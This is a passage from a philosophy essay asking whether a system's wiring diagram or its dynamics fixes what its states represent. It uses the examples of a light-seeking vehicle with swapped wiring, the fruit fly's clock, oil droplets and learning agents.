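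Lee and Calder require more than resemblance for structural representation. The vehicle cannot use u offline or detect its own mistakes, so u is not a structural representation with either wiring. They leave open whether u represents in some other way. Their main example is the rat's map of its surroundings. Cells in the map fire at particular places, and both their firing rates and the strength of the connections between them correspond to distances. An investigator could discover that correspondence from recordings and anatomy, but to show that the rat uses the map offline, she would also have to follow the cells' activity over time while the rat was planning a route.

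Frances Egan gives content a smaller role. She separates the mathematical function a mechanism computes from the content a theorist adds to connect the computation with the task. The vehicle's unit computes a subtraction with either wiring. Someone explaining how the vehicle avoids lamps might say the result represents light on the left, and a mechanic might say it means "turn right". On Egan's view, they need not disagree about any fact.

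Chemero also called representational descriptions a gloss, but Egan thinks the gloss is useful because it shows how the computation helps to perform the task. To write one, the theorist has to know what the mechanism computes. She can tell this from the wiring of the vehicle. Mante and colleagues' trained network, however, ignores irrelevant evidence through the way its state settles, so she would need to know its dynamics.

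| What fixes content | Content of positive activity after the swap | Dependency thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable indication | light on the left | false, unless a record of the agent in action counts as dynamics |
| Use and history of selection | power on the left, as before | true, if tracing how the consumer uses the state counts as dynamics |
| Success of present use | light on the left or the right, depending on the goal | true, because content depends on what each action leads to |
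| Resemblance, offline use and detection of error | not a structural representation | open |
| The theorist's gloss | whatever suits the explanation | open |

None of these theories requires a complete state-space analysis in every case. If history contributes to content, a complete description of the agent's present parts is not enough to determine what its states represent.

### The same diagram with different contents

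The best argument against the mechanist is that a wiring diagram is compatible with too many accounts of what a system's states represent. The diagram leaves out how strongly and how quickly the parts affect one another, and these facts can determine whether a state carries any information.

The fruit fly's clock shows how. Let x be the amount by which the protein exceeds its average level. In an invented loop where a high level now causes a fall after a delay of T hours,

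dx/dt = −a x(t − T)

If T is 8 and a is below about 0.2 per hour, any disturbance dies away. Above that value, a disturbance grows into an oscillation, which in a real cell would stop growing because the chemicals are limited. The diagram is the same in both cases, since the gene makes the protein and the protein inhibits the gene, but only the loop with the larger value of a can keep time through days of darkness. Biologists also had to find out whether the feedback in the real clock could sustain a rhythm, and Zednik describes how Albert Goldbeter used a dynamical analysis to show that it could.

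The diagram of a controller also leaves out the body and the surroundings. The network stays the same when someone swaps the plugs at the wheels. It would also stay the same if microphones with the same output range replaced the light sensors, but u would then vary with the direction of sounds.

A mechanist can reply that any serious account of a mechanism includes more than a diagram. Bechtel's definition includes what the parts do and how their activity is organised over time, and Zednik extends mechanisms into the environment. I think this reply succeeds, but an account that includes the sensors, the wheels, the lamp and the rate at which the vehicle turns already contains the equation for θ. The mechanist can therefore say that no separate dynamical account was necessary, but must accept that the representational description used dynamics.

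The representational description may use very little of the dynamical account, however. An investigator can discover that positive activity turns the vehicle to the right just by switching the unit on and watching.

### The same equations with different contents

The solar-powered vehicle with its plugs swapped and the vehicle whose ancestors avoided heat both turn according to dθ/dt = sin θ, so any prediction about how one will turn also holds for the other. But the first is a broken light-seeker and the second is a working light-avoider, and on Millikan's theory their units represent different things. Anyone who accepts that history contributes to content should therefore reject the dynamicist's claim that dynamics alone determine it.

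Some things move in this way without having any function. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, discuss oil droplets that propel themselves along chemical gradients, much as bacteria do. They deny that the droplets are cognitive, but think that such systems can expose mistaken assumptions about which behaviours need internal representations. An equation like the vehicle's might describe a droplet's heading very well without giving anyone a reason to say that the droplet was right or wrong about where the chemical was.

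An agent's goal can't be read from its attractors alone, because what a system reliably ends up doing may not be what it is for. A playground swing reliably ends up hanging still, but that is not its purpose. If attractors did determine goals, a machine that consistently failed would be doing what it was for, and its failure would not count as a malfunction.

The dependency thesis concerns a prior dynamical analysis of the same system, and an account of a whole lineage analyzes a different one. This is the problem with a better reply, that evolution is itself a dynamical process and a sufficiently broad account would include the ancestors and what happened to them.

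Mechanists have to make a similar choice, because Craver's rule requires them to choose a phenomenon to explain before they can say where a mechanism ends. Explaining "how the vehicle finds power" involves almost the same parts of the swapped machine as explaining "how the vehicle turns from light", but the machine's behaviour counts as a failure only if the chosen phenomenon is finding power.

Agents that learn during their lives give an investigator more evidence about what their states represent. Suppose the vehicle turns left at a rate of wu, where w is 1 with the original wiring and −1 after the swap, and can adjust w according to the results of its turns. After the swap, w should climb back towards 1 if the vehicle was built to gather power, but stay at −1 if it was built to avoid heat. The two vehicles no longer have the same equations, and someone who watched for long enough could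 tell which had been making a mistake.

This is close to the error-detecting ability that Lee and Calder require. They doubt that anyone could observe an agent detecting an error unless the agent changed something in response. If an agent learns, then a dynamical account of both its learning and its steering can provide evidence about function that a diagram of the finished network cannot. The Sussex robots and Beer's agent kept the same connections throughout their lives, so researchers had to look for that evidence in the scoring rule.
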